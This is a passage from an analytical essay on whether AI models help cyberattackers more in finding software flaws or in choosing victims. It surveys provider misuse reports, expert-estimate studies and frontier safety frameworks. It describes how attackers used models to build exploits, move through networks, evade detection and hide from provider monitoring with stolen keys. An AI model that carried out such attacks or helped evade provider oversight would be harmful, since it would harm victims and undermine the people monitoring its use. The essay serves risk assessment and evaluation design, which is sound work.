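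The exploit worked only for an attacker who already had a valid username and password. If 10,000 organizations ran the program and the criminals had passwords for 2% of them, the flaw would have given them access to 200 systems. More stolen passwords would then have helped them as much as a better exploit.

Nobody knows how much damage the exploit would have done. Google says that finding the exploit may have prevented the attack. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the criminals' own mistakes probably interfered with the attack. In the same article, John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, says there are "probably many more" such zero-days. That's a reasonable guess, but one case isn't enough to estimate how many there are.

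Google also describes a North Korean group that sent a model thousands of prompts to analyze known flaws and test exploits for them. Of these cases, this one comes closest to using AI to choose which flaw to exploit, although the group seems to have been building a stock of exploits rather than picking the best one for a particular victim. Other attackers had already chosen large companies as targets and asked models to map those companies' departments and suppliers, which helps in deciding which employees to deceive.

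### Cases from the second half of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Several are directly relevant to whether AI helps attackers more in choosing targets or in finding flaws.

The strongest evidence that AI helps attackers find flaws comes from a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates, one of whom had been an intern at a security company. The group had Claude search around the clock for new flaws in the software of security products and network equipment. One of these searches produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, and the group used its own laboratory to confirm several flaws in a major security product.

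For comparison, Google counted an average of 11 zero-days a month exploited by all attackers in 2026. Many of the group's findings may have been false alarms or useless in practice. Still, if one small group can find this many candidates, a shortage of new flaws probably isn't limiting it. Anthropic says the group tried to exploit equipment belonging to several governments, but doesn't say that any of the new flaws got the group in. The group also got in through weak or stolen passwords.

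This group also automated part of how it chose victims. Its software looked for exposed systems in the sectors the group had selected, compared them with known flaws, and used the results to widen the next search. The searches covered foreign governments, but the operators still decided where to put the most effort, and they concentrated their hands-on work on victims in China.

A clearer example of a new flaw leading to break-ins is a French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties, media organizations and think tanks, and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. The hacktivist broke into at least four victims' websites through a previously undocumented WordPress flaw, using an exploit Claude had helped develop. Anthropic doesn't say who found the flaw. Because the hacktivist had chosen the victims for their politics, a well-defended party couldn't simply be replaced with an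 easier one. A new flaw should be most useful in that situation.

The hacktivist also used AI to build a search engine that combined the stolen data with tens of millions of records from other breaches. Sorting the data this way caused much of the harm, because anyone could then search by name for people affiliated with the targeted political movement.

Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to leak it, have used AI to exploit stolen passwords. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and access keys that developers had left in the code. A criminal who works this way finds a key first and then learns whose it is, so who becomes a victim depends largely on whose keys are exposed.

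AI seems to have been most useful for finding routes onward once attackers had initial access. In one intrusion, the attacker went from a single stolen key to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, an affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. Anthropic says that the operators often didn't understand the networks they were in and left the details to the model. Attackers like these gain much more from AI's help in choosing a path than experts would.

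Anthropic links another case to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. The operators attacked Ukrainian and European government bodies and makers of military drones, and a person made each targeting decision. They used AI to compile lists of people to deceive, rebuild malware whenever security products detected it, and organize hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. They also compromised companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and used guest information to pick out people connected with Ukraine, though Anthropic doesn't say whether they used AI for the selection.

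Google reported similar trends in September and November. According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, attackers used AI agents to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of passwords in under six hours. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the hackers used a system called exploit_agent. Google says such tools are fast but leave obvious traces. This fits Irregular's tests, in which GPT-6 Astra was hardly any better than its predecessor at evading detection.

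| Attacker | AI's main role | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortionist | Finding exposed systems, sorting stolen data, setting ransoms | At least 17 organizations potentially affected | Anthropic, August 2025 |
| Chinese state-sponsored group | Finding weak points and routes, sorting stolen data | A handful of intrusions among about 30 targets | Anthropic, November 2025 |
| Criminals planning a mass attack | Writing a zero-day exploit and probably finding the flaw | Maker fixed the flaw; attack may have been prevented | Google, May 2026 |
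| Chinese-speaking group | Searching for new flaws and exposed systems | About 50 organizations targeted, at least three compromised | Anthropic, September 2026 |
| French-speaking hacktivist | Developing an exploit, making stolen data searchable | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets | Anthropic, September 2026 |
| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | Finding routes and extracting data | Several large thefts, one affecting about 200 customers of one provider | Anthropic, September 2026 |
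| Russian espionage group | Compiling lists of people, evading detection, sorting data | More than 20 organizations targeted; email stolen from at least eight | Anthropic, September 2026 |

In most of these cases, people chose the victims, or at least the kind of victim. Anthropic says that in its 2026 cases in general, people were still heavily involved in selecting targets, reviewing results and making money from them. It also argues that AI makes "previously marginal targets viable" by cutting the cost of each attack. This agrees with the economic models, but Anthropic gives no figures on whether victims have become smaller or poorer.

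### Which stages attackers use AI for

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) cover many more attackers in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched 13,873 observed actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attack techniques.

| Use of AI | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Any technique for evading defenses | 84.4% |
| Developing malicious software | 67% |
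| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Moving between machines in a network | 6.5% |

This breakdown may understate how often AI helps with path choice, because the catalog has no entry for an AI model deciding where to go next inside a network. The espionage group from November 2025 shows how much a count of techniques can miss. It used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated medium-risk, yet it received the maximum risk score of 100. The researchers attribute the difference to the way the group had AI join the stages together.

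The 54 accounts that used AI to move between machines had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Guru and colleagues treat this as a marker of the most dangerous attackers. However, the score doesn't measure actual damage, and it partly reflects how much the model contributed and how much harm could result, so an account that uses AI inside a victim's network would tend to score higher anyway.

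The share of accounts rated medium-risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that some of the increase may come from better detection. They also saw a modest shift from building tools toward work inside networks, such as identifying user accounts.

How often attackers use AI for a task is a poor measure of how much it helps them. Suppose AI saves 560 criminals a day each of writing malware they could have bought, and lets ten others complete thefts they couldn't have completed otherwise. The second use probably does more harm, even though it is rarer.

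The product matters too. About 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code, so it isn't surprising that so many wanted help with programming. Google, which mostly sees misuse of Gemini, says that attackers use language models most often for research and troubleshooting. (Google DeepMind has analyzed a larger set of 12,000 misuse attempts.)

### What the companies can't see and why they publish

The 832 accounts are only those that Anthropic detected, banned and knew enough about to classify. The case reports are even more selective. Anthropic says its September cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it found, so the number that involved a new flaw can't show how common that is among attackers.

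Some attackers also hide by using stolen access keys. The French-speaking hacktivist used only stolen keys for a month, which made the activity appear to come from the keys' owners. Several ShinyHunters affiliates switched to their victims' keys during an attack. Providers will miss some attackers who do this, and they can't detect attackers who run open-weight models on their own computers.

The September cases probably also understate how much AI can help attackers find flaws. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards and include its best models for finding flaws. The attackers used weaker models, and might rely less on stolen passwords and known flaws if they had access to better ones.

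Both companies have commercial reasons to publicize alarming cases. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) announced the November findings alongside a Google product that uses Gemini to defend against such attacks. In its espionage report, Anthropic justifies continuing to release models that attackers can misuse by saying that the same abilities make Claude "crucial for cyber defense". But a company doesn't obviously gain by announcing that spies used its product to break into government agencies.

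Critics complain that outsiders can't check the claims. The National (2026) quotes a social media user who said in response to Anthropic's September report that the company "says more stuff that cannot be verified". Anthropic says it publishes because it has a responsibility to disclose misuse and help others recognize it, but this doesn't answer the complaint.

The complaint applies more to some cases than to others. The espionage report names no victims and lists no technical traces that other investigators could look for. The September report does list such traces for several operations, and Anthropic notes that Microsoft had independently described the hotel Wi-Fi attacks in July. But technical traces and outside accounts mostly show that an attack happened. The evidence of what AI did is in the attacker's conversations with the model, which only the provider has.

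Even a provider with complete records couldn't say how much AI helped attackers, because nobody observed the same attackers working without it. Anthropic tries to estimate how AI affected the speed, scale and depth of attacks, and some of its examples are persuasive, such as one person searching 1.8 million apps. But criminals were collecting stolen passwords and robbing software providers before they had AI. Anthropic also points out that people directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins, so more automation doesn't necessarily mean more harm.

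The reports are probably least informative about how attackers choose victims. When an operator begins by typing in a target, the provider sees only the result of the decision. The operator may have followed orders, bought a list of companies or asked another company's model for suggestions. Private searches for new flaws can be just as invisible if the attacker runs them on another model and never uses the exploit where anyone will notice. Providers see the work in between best, and that is also where they report AI doing the most.

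## Expert estimates of where AI saves attackers the most effort

Because AI providers can't measure how much effort their models save attackers, two groups of researchers have asked security experts to estimate it. At Google DeepMind, Rodriguez and colleagues had experts estimate how much effort each stage of an attack takes without AI, which indicates where AI could save the most. The research organization SaferAI had experts estimate how AI changes the number of attacks, their chance of success and the damage they do.

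### What each stage costs without AI

Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main danger is that AI could drastically reduce the effort needed for attack stages that used to require months of work or rare skills. To track how AI changes the effort each stage takes, they use a basket of attack types, much as economists measure inflation by tracking the price of a typical basket of goods.

The researchers analyzed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from over 20 countries, along with databases of past incidents. They chose seven types of attack to study: phishing, malware, denial of service (flooding a system with traffic), intercepting communications, zero-day attacks, and two ways of attacking websites. They favored types that are common, severe and likely to benefit from AI, so the seven aren't a representative sample of all attacks.

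The cost survey covers thirteen very damaging attacks from 2010 onward, including the Stuxnet sabotage operation, the 2017 WannaCry and NotPetya outbreaks, the SolarWinds espionage campaign, and the breaches of Equifax, Target, Anthem and Marriott.

Ten security experts at Google each estimated the costs of two of the attacks. Seven attacks had two estimates and six had one. For each stage of an attack, the expert gave a range for the days of work and for direct expenses such as hardware. A second expert then commented on the estimate, and the first could revise it. The researchers priced the work at $500,000 a year and calculated each stage's share of the total cost.

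| Stage | Average share of cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 35.9% | 9 |
| Reconnaissance | 19.2% | 7 |
| Actions on objectives | 17.6% | 5 |
| Exploitation | 9.8% | 4 |
| Delivery | 8.3% | 4 |
| Command and control | 6.4% | 3 |
| Installation | 3.2% | 2 |

(The shares add up to about 100%, so they seem to be averages over all thirteen attacks, although the paper's wording suggests that each covers only the attacks in which that stage was a bottleneck.)

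The saving from AI is then

saving = stage's share of the cost × fraction of the stage's cost that AI removes.

If AI halves the cost of weaponization, an average attack costs about 18% less, and an attacker with a fixed budget can carry out about 22% more attacks. Halving the cost of reconnaissance saves about 10% and allows about 11% more attacks. AI would have to cut the cost of reconnaissance by about 94% to save as much as it would by halving the cost of weaponization.

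The ranking changes if you average dollars instead of shares. Actions on objectives then come first, at $525,000, compared with $206,700 for weaponization and $44,800 for reconnaissance. But just one of the thirteen attacks, SolarWinds, accounts for nearly all of the $525,000. Without it, the average for actions on objectives drops to $16,500, and their share of the cost falls from 17.6% to 11%.

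### Why the cost shares don't settle the question

Weaponization costs almost twice as much as reconnaissance in these figures, but that doesn't by itself show that AI helps most by finding flaws, because weaponization covers much more than that. It also includes building malware and preparing it for delivery, and the misuse records for this stage include requests to add encryption to malware and to invent company profiles. Some of the thirteen attacks didn't need a new flaw; the Equifax intruders, for example, used one that was already public.

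Reconnaissance also includes more than choosing targets. In the misuse records, it covers research on particular CVEs, the staff of target organizations, and the computer systems of victims the attacker had already picked. Reconnaissance and actions on objectives, which include path choice, together make up 36.8% of the average cost, slightly more than weaponization.

Suppose that finding flaws takes a quarter of the effort in weaponization, and choosing victims and flaws takes half of the effort in reconnaissance. Halving the effort of finding flaws would then save 4.5% of the total, and halving the effort of choosing would save 4.8%. Those fractions are invented, but they are consistent with the survey.

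The survey probably also understates the work of choosing a victim. The experts estimated what it would take to repeat a known attack on a known victim, so they had no reason to count time spent studying companies the attacker rejected.

A more basic problem is that cost doesn't measure harm. Suppose an attack costs $100,000, including $10,000 to choose the victim. If AI made that choice for free, the attacker would save 10%. If AI still cost $10,000 but found a victim with twice as much to lose, the attacker would save nothing and do twice the damage. Rodriguez and colleagues list target selection among the bottlenecks for zero-day attacks and expect AI to help with it.

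They then gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early 2025 model, 50 challenges based on the bottlenecks. It solved 11, but this is weak evidence of what current models can do. The published percentages are consistent with 6 successes in 15 challenges on avoiding detection and similar skills, 3 in 10 on developing malware, 1 in 9 on gathering information and 1 in 16 on exploiting flaws. The model scored higher on gathering information (11%) than on exploiting flaws (6%), but each score represents a single success.

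### How SaferAI models the harm

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to estimate harm directly. For each kind of attack, they calculate

expected harm per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success.

They built nine such models and graded the attackers from OC1 to OC5 on a scale of "operational capacity" developed at RAND, an American research institute.

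| Attacker | Attack | Victim |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: an amateur with up to $1,000 | Phishing, then altering an invoice | Small or medium-sized organization |
| OC2: one to three people with about $10,000 | Buying stolen passwords, then stealing data for extortion | Small or medium-sized organization with valuable data |
| OC2 | Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals | Small or medium-sized company |
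| OC3: about ten professionals with up to $1 million | Denial of service | Bank, retailer, telecom or internet company |
| OC3 | Ransomware | Small or medium-sized company |
| OC3 | Ransomware | Large company |
| OC4: a leading state hacking unit | Sabotage | Regional electricity company |
| OC4 | Sabotage | Large electricity company serving several states |
| OC5: the top unit of a leading state | Espionage | Maker of missiles or aircraft |

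An attack has to succeed at each of several steps from the MITRE ATT&CK catalog, so its probability of success is the product of the steps' success rates. The table gives the success rates without AI for five steps in the model of ransomware against small companies. If AI made one step certain to succeed, the attack's probability of success would rise by a factor of 1 divided by that step's rate without AI.

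| Step | Success without AI | Largest possible gain from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Getting into the network (initial access) | 60% | × 1.67 |
| Running malicious code (execution) | 50% | × 2 |
| Gaining more permissions (privilege escalation) | 70% | × 1.43 |
| Reaching other machines (lateral movement) | 65% | × 1.54 |
| Encrypting the victim's data (impact) | 80% | × 1.25 |

About 11% of attempts get through all five steps, before considering whether the victim pays. Attackers already succeed at most of these steps more than half the time, so even perfect AI can't improve any one of them much. The number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage have no such limit.

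### Human experts and simulated ones

Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts to a *Delphi study*, and nine took part. In this kind of study, experts make estimates separately, discuss their disagreements and then estimate again. Murray and colleagues asked them how likely an attacker is to succeed at a given step if an AI model can solve a given task. The tasks came from BountyBench and from Cybench, a collection of hacking puzzles.

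Each expert had to make 50 estimates, with reasons and ranges, for the model of ransomware against small companies. A later SaferAI post, *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, reports that this study cost $10,000 and took eight weeks. For the other eight models, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the results for implausible numbers.

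The human experts disagreed about what limits ransomware gangs. Some argued that affiliates spend most of their time on technical work such as finding flaws and writing exploits, so AI would let them attack more often. Others thought gangs might not want to attack more often, because that would draw attention. Some also doubted that a lack of skill keeps people out of the business, since the LockBit gang had asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin.

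The experts were also divided on whether AI would increase ransoms. AI might find more damaging data to threaten victims with, but many companies pay or refuse as a matter of policy, and gangs already base their demands on a company's size. If that's right, more accurate revenue estimates from AI won't earn a gang much more.

The researchers tested the simulated experts on the same small-company model. Their probability estimates were within 6% of the human estimates on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the size of the damage, were often lower, by as much as 70%. The human experts' estimates of the total increase in risk were sometimes more than ten times those of the simulated experts. The simulated experts also sometimes predicted less harm from a more capable AI, which makes little sense because, under the question's assumptions, it could do everything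 the weaker one could.

Simulated experts produced the results for eight of the nine models, after being compared with nine human experts on only one model. The human estimates weren't entirely reliable either. One expert's estimate for attackers with AI was only a third of the figure for attackers without it. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) describes another test of simulated security experts, part of which compares them with just six human experts.

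### Which factors and steps gained most

With the AI of late 2025, estimated harm increased in seven of the nine models. To divide the credit, Murray and colleagues compare the logarithms of the gains. When every factor rises,

a factor's share of the credit = log(its gain) / sum of the logs of all the gains.

If AI multiplies the number of attackers by 1.5, attempts by 1.2, the chance of success by 1.8 and the damage by 1.1, harm rises about 3.6-fold. The chance of success accounts for 46% of the increase, the number of attackers for 32%, attempts for 14% and damage for 7%.

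In the results, none of the four factors was consistently the most important. The same factor could contribute most of the increase in one model and almost nothing in another. The number of attempts per attacker never contributed the most, partly because the simulated experts expected gangs to worry about the police and run short of infrastructure.

The chance of success rose most for the execution, impact and initial access steps, according to the paper's summary. Its detailed results also include lateral movement and privilege escalation, and the pattern varied a lot between models.

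These models have no separate factor for finding flaws or for choosing victims. AI that finds flaws could make it easier to get into a network or gain permissions, and free up time for more attempts. AI that chooses victims could pick companies that are easier to break into, are more likely to pay or have more to lose. A gain in initial access could therefore come from either a better exploit or a weaker victim.

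In some of their models, Murray and colleagues also fixed the success rate for reconnaissance at 100%, reasoning that an attack can't begin until the attacker has done it. They acknowledge that good reconnaissance can lead an attacker to a more vulnerable and lucrative industry, but they count that benefit under other steps. Reconnaissance therefore can't appear among the steps that gained most in those models, however much AI improves it.

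They did the same with resource development, the ATT&CK step that covers building or obtaining malware and exploits. This and reconnaissance correspond roughly to weaponization and reconnaissance, the two stages that took the most work in Google DeepMind's survey. The studies therefore seem to point to different parts of an attack mainly because Rodriguez and colleagues estimated how much work each stage takes, while Murray and colleagues estimated where attacks fail and how AI would change that. If an attacker spent weeks preparing an exploit that almost always works, that work would count heavily in the first study but hardly at all in the second.

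Estimated harm fell in the models of espionage and of ransomware against large companies. According to the simulated experts, the AI of late 2025 might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Part of the fall was a statistical artifact, because the simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the estimates without AI, which lowered the averages.

Results for the small-company model also depended on the AI's assumed ability. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* reports that, with the AI of late 2025, most of the increase in the chance of success came from privilege escalation and little from lateral movement, the step that depends most on path choice. With an AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks, the gains were more evenly spread and included lateral movement. Models have improved so much since 2025 that the second set of estimates is probably the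 better guide to what attackers could do with today's best models.

Murray and colleagues describe their results as illustrative and warn against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They hope that publishing specific estimates will help experts find out where they disagree. Their models assume that defenders don't respond to better attacks and that attackers can get around an AI model's safeguards.

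In the comments on the SaferAI post, a critic argued for asking experts directly about total damage, because the models treat the number of attacks and the damage per attack as independent. If AI made attacks more profitable, for example, their number might rise sharply. This matters for choosing victims because a gang that finds richer victims would attract imitators. SaferAI accepted the problem in its reply, but argued that experts find narrow questions easier to answer and that a single total wouldn't show where the harm comes from.

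### Whether AI lets attackers reach bigger victims

Murray and colleagues distinguish three kinds of uplift:

- *Efficacy uplift* is the probability of success with AI divided by the probability without it.
- *Volume uplift* is the total number of attempts with AI divided by the number without it.
- *Target uplift* is the extent to which AI lets attackers who used to go after small victims move on to larger, richer and perhaps better-defended ones.

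They have no formula for target uplift, so they compared pairs of models in which the same kind of attacker goes after either small or large victims. They looked at the numbers of attackers and successful attacks.

In the ransomware models, AI gave attackers no clear help in choosing targets. It increased the number of attackers going after small companies but hardly changed the number going after large ones. Successful attacks also rose sharply against small companies and only modestly against large ones.

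The results for electricity companies were mixed. As AI improved, the number of attackers going after large companies rose relative to the number going after small ones, which suggests some target uplift. But successful attacks increased less against large companies than against small ones.

The ransomware result agrees with Carlini's argument that AI will make small victims worth attacking. It is weak evidence, though, because only simulated experts estimated the figures for large companies, and they tended to give lower numbers than people did. In these models, attackers also demand about $1 million from a large company, ten times what they demand from a small one, so even a modest shift toward large companies could do a lot of damage.

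Target uplift is different from getting better at choosing victims. A gang could get much better at choosing among small companies without ever attacking a large one. Finding a flaw could cause target uplift, for example if a new zero-day let a gang break into a large company it had wanted to attack for years.

### Newer surveys and the case of worms

More recent work with experts hasn't produced a better ranking of the stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which adapts Google DeepMind's version of the attack chain, concludes that AI can now help attackers at several steps. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 272 experts about AI risks in general, one expert describes tools that "identify vulnerabilities, and scale up personalized attack scripts". The expert mentions both finding flaws and tailoring attacks to victims but doesn't compare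 them.

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) identifies a single bottleneck, but only for attacks using worms that destroy or encrypt data. Worms are malicious programs that spread from machine to machine by themselves. The study surveyed cybersecurity experts and people with strong forecasting records between July 2025 and January 2026, with 17 to 21 respondents in each round.

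Such a worm needs what Halstead and Righetti call an *elite exploit*, which has to work on widely used software, give the attacker extensive control and spread without anyone clicking on anything. The respondents broadly agreed that developing one is much harder than the other tasks, often by a factor of ten or more. If one task takes ten times as long as each of five others, it accounts for two-thirds of the work, so halving the time it takes saves a third of the total.

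History supports this view. In April 2017, the Shadow Brokers leaked advanced exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed. Within two months, other attackers had used them in WannaCry and NotPetya, which caused about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage by Halstead and Righetti's estimates. Those attackers launched their worms soon after someone else had supplied the hardest part, the exploits.

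Attackers also have less choice of victims with a worm, since it spreads to whatever vulnerable machines it can reach. NotPetya's makers designed it to confine the damage to Ukraine, but it caused severe harm around the world. The survey is therefore good evidence that exploits matter most for worms, but it doesn't show that they matter most for extortionists, who need a victim willing to pay.

Halstead and Righetti asked what would happen if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months. They used a model that multiplied separate factors, and they also asked directly about total damage, as SaferAI's critic preferred. In the model, expected damage from the first major worm attack rose by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. In the direct estimates, the median probability of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly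 tripled.

The researchers recommend treating these figures only as order-of-magnitude estimates. The respondents also read a draft of the report before answering, which may have made them more likely to agree with its account of the bottleneck.

The median expert expected AI to give hackers this ability in 2031, and the median forecaster in 2029. Both forecasts predate Mythos Preview, and Halstead and Righetti now consider them conservative.

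## What this means for testing models for dangerous cyber capabilities

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish policies on which abilities would call for stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve such policies. If AI helps attackers mainly by finding flaws, testing how well models do this is a good basis for these policies. But if it helps them mainly by choosing targets, a model could do badly on all of those tests and still help attackers a great deal.

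### What the frameworks count as dangerous

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two cyber levels, High and Critical. Version 2 of the framework, from 2025, sets High at removing existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations. A model can do that by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. According to OpenAI, a model is Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

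- It can find flaws and develop working zero-day exploits of all severities in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help.
- It can devise and carry out novel attacks from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a broad goal.

A model can meet the discovery condition without ever choosing a victim. The whole-attack condition might require it to choose one, depending on the goal. The definition would allow a goal that names the victim, such as "steal this company's designs", or one that leaves the choice to the model, such as "make as much money as you can".

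Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the cyber threshold if it gives attackers enough uplift to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The framework covers help with preparing an attack as well as carrying it out, so help in choosing victims should count. But it doesn't mention target choice or explain how to calculate the additional harm. In practice, Google relies on "early warning evaluations" to show when a model is getting close to the threshold.

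Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no threshold for cyberattacks. Two of its four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could carry out sabotage, and one concerns automated research. The policy requires a risk report on at least those threats every three to six months, but the report doesn't have to cover cyberattacks. Even so, Anthropic blocks high-risk cybersecurity work on Fable 5, the general-use version of Mythos 5.

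Anthropic says its Frontier Compliance Framework, which a California law requires it to publish, covers cyber offense and sorts models into tiers by capability. The company has also drafted a scale for rating *jailbreaks*, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards. IT Brief New Zealand reports that a jailbreak counts as severe only if it gives attackers something that isn't already widely available, or greatly reduces the expertise, time or resources they need. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a famous flaw in a logging program. A model that found the flaw before it became public would have given attackers a major advantage, but finding it today would give them none because ordinary scanners can already detect it.

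In the European Union, AI companies can sign the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, says the code's safety chapter sets a minimum standard far beyond current industry practice. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy that draws mainly on the code, describes cyber risk as enabling large, sophisticated attacks. This includes greatly lowering barriers to entry or greatly increasing the impact attackers can achieve. Attackers can increase their impact by choosing better targets.

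The code lets companies define their own levels of risk. As an illustration, METR suggests a level at which a model succeeds half the time on hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. The broad definition of the risk could cover target choice, but this measurable version leaves it out because somebody else chooses the challenges.

| Framework | What makes a model dangerous | Target choice |
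|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Removing bottlenecks by automating attacks or the discovery and exploitation of flaws | Not named |
| OpenAI, Critical | Exploiting new flaws in many hardened systems, or completing novel attacks | Included only if the goal leaves the target open |
| Google | Enough help with attacks to add severe expected harm | Included in principle, not named |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | No cyber threshold | Not included |
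| EU code | Lowering barriers to entry or increasing impact | Included in principle, not named |

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, advises companies to write detailed attack scenarios and identify the bottlenecks where AI would help most. A company that did this for ransomware would have to consider whether choosing victims is one of those bottlenecks. Starting with scenarios seems better than starting with a fixed list of hacking skills, because the bottlenecks can differ between a ransomware gang and a spy agency.

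### Why OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical

OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. In August 2026, it announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and by the model's release on September 3, it had decided that Astra was Critical. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives a reason that nearly restates the discovery condition. Either condition is enough for a Critical rating, so OpenAI didn't need to know whether Astra could choose a victim.

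The system card's tests left the following decisions to the model.

| Test | What the testers supplied | What the model had to work out |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 41 known flaws in one JavaScript engine, with their fixes | How to exploit each flaw |
| ExploitGym | 869 known flaws, each with a way to trigger it | How to exploit each flaw |
| SEC-bench Pro | Two JavaScript engines | Where the flaws were and how to trigger them |
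| Sandbox Bench | 22 targets with their source code | Which flaw to use and how to exploit it |
| OpenAI's expert-supervised tests | A browser and an operating system, among other hardened software | Which flaws to use and how to combine them |
| Irregular's CyScenarioBench | Ten long attack scenarios | Which steps to take and in what order |

The testers who ran OpenAI's updated version of ExploitBench had already decided which software was worth attacking. While working on the recent flaws included in it, Astra found two unknown ones and chose to use them in its exploits.

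Whether Astra meets the discovery condition also depends partly on how strictly one reads the words "many" and "hardened". OpenAI names only two kinds of target in its expert-supervised tests. In Irregular's broader tests, Astra successfully attacked browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but none that was fully hardened.

The UK AI Security Institute's Zero Energy test is better evidence for the whole-attack condition. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over a hardened network in the test, and the institute said in December that the result supports the Critical rating for both models. But even in this test, the institute had picked the company and told the models which systems to take over.

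Anthropic's tests have the same gap. In its summary of Mythos 5.1's cyber results, Anthropic names ExploitBench, ExploitGym, OSS-Fuzz and Firefox 147, all of which give the model either a flaw or a program to attack. A model could get a perfect score on every test in this section and still pick victims no better than chance.

### What a test of choosing targets would compare

OpenAI already tests a similar kind of judgment in biology. In one test, Astra predicts which variants of a virus used in gene therapy will assemble properly, and testers compare its ranking with laboratory measurements. Astra scored 0.528, where 1 is a perfect ranking, and a simple method using a free biology model scored 0.288. OpenAI's preliminary warning level, based on expert advice, is 0.600. Several of its other biology tests use unpublished laboratory results, so the model can't have memorized the answers.

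A cyber version would need similar comparisons. As in a fair test of ranking flaws, testers would use attacks that happened after the model's training ended and compare the model with free tools such as EPSS. They would also compare it with chance to see whether it has any skill. Comparing it with experts would show which attackers benefit, since a model that beats beginners but not experts would mostly help beginners.

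The frameworks are about harm, so the result should be too:

added harm = number of attempts × (harm per attempt with the model − harm per attempt without it).

The answer depends heavily on what "without it" means. Suppose a gang makes 100 attempts a month, and the attempts cause an average of $4,500 of harm each when the model chooses the victims. These figures and the others below are invented.

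| How the gang would otherwise choose | Harm per attempt | Harm the model adds per month |
|---|---|---|
| At random | $1,000 | $350,000 |
| With free scores | $3,000 | $150,000 |
| With an expert's help | $4,000 | $50,000 |
| With an older AI model | $4,300 | $20,000 |

Google's threshold compares a model with a world without generative AI, so a gang without an expert would count as causing $150,000 of added harm. A company that applied the rule in Anthropic's jailbreak scale to new models would count only $20,000 if the older model was widely available.

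Google's baseline better measures how much more dangerous AI has made the world, while Anthropic's better measures how much difference a single release makes. But under Anthropic's rule, ten releases that each added $20,000 might never be judged severe, even though together they would add $200,000. Google partly combines the two approaches, because it can consider other firms' public models when deciding whether to release a model that has crossed its threshold.

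A test's results also depend on whether it measures the attacker's profit or the harm to victims. Rewarding the model for finding victims who will pay would measure profit, and the most profitable victims can be quite different from those an attack would harm most. A hospital, for example, might pay little or no ransom and still suffer enormous harm.

How well a model chooses flaws would be the easiest to test, since researchers would know within a month which predictions were right. Testing how well it chooses victims is much harder. A ranking of real companies would be useful to criminals, and nobody could check most of it, because most of the companies would never be attacked.

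One solution is to test models on anonymized records of past attacks from insurers or the police, who know what each victim lost. A model is less likely to have read about attacks that never became public. However, these records leave out the companies that attackers considered and rejected. A test based on them could show whether a model can tell lucrative victims from unprofitable ones, but not whether it can find the lucrative ones among thousands of companies.

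Testers could also have the model choose its targets inside a cyber range. They could build ten imaginary companies, let the model attack any three, and compare the harm with the harm in runs where an expert or a random draw picked the three. This would also test whether the model can carry out the attacks it plans. The attacks would cost little to run, but building the networks would be slow, since Zero Energy alone took five months. The imaginary companies would also reflect their designers' beliefs about who pays, which is part of what the test is meant to find out.

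Enough incident reports under the *Code of Practice for GPAI* might eventually show whether attackers who use AI pick different victims. Companies that sign the code must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, and must describe the harm, the victim and the chain of events that led to the breach. The reports would cover only the attacks that companies can connect to their models.

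### How such a test could mislead

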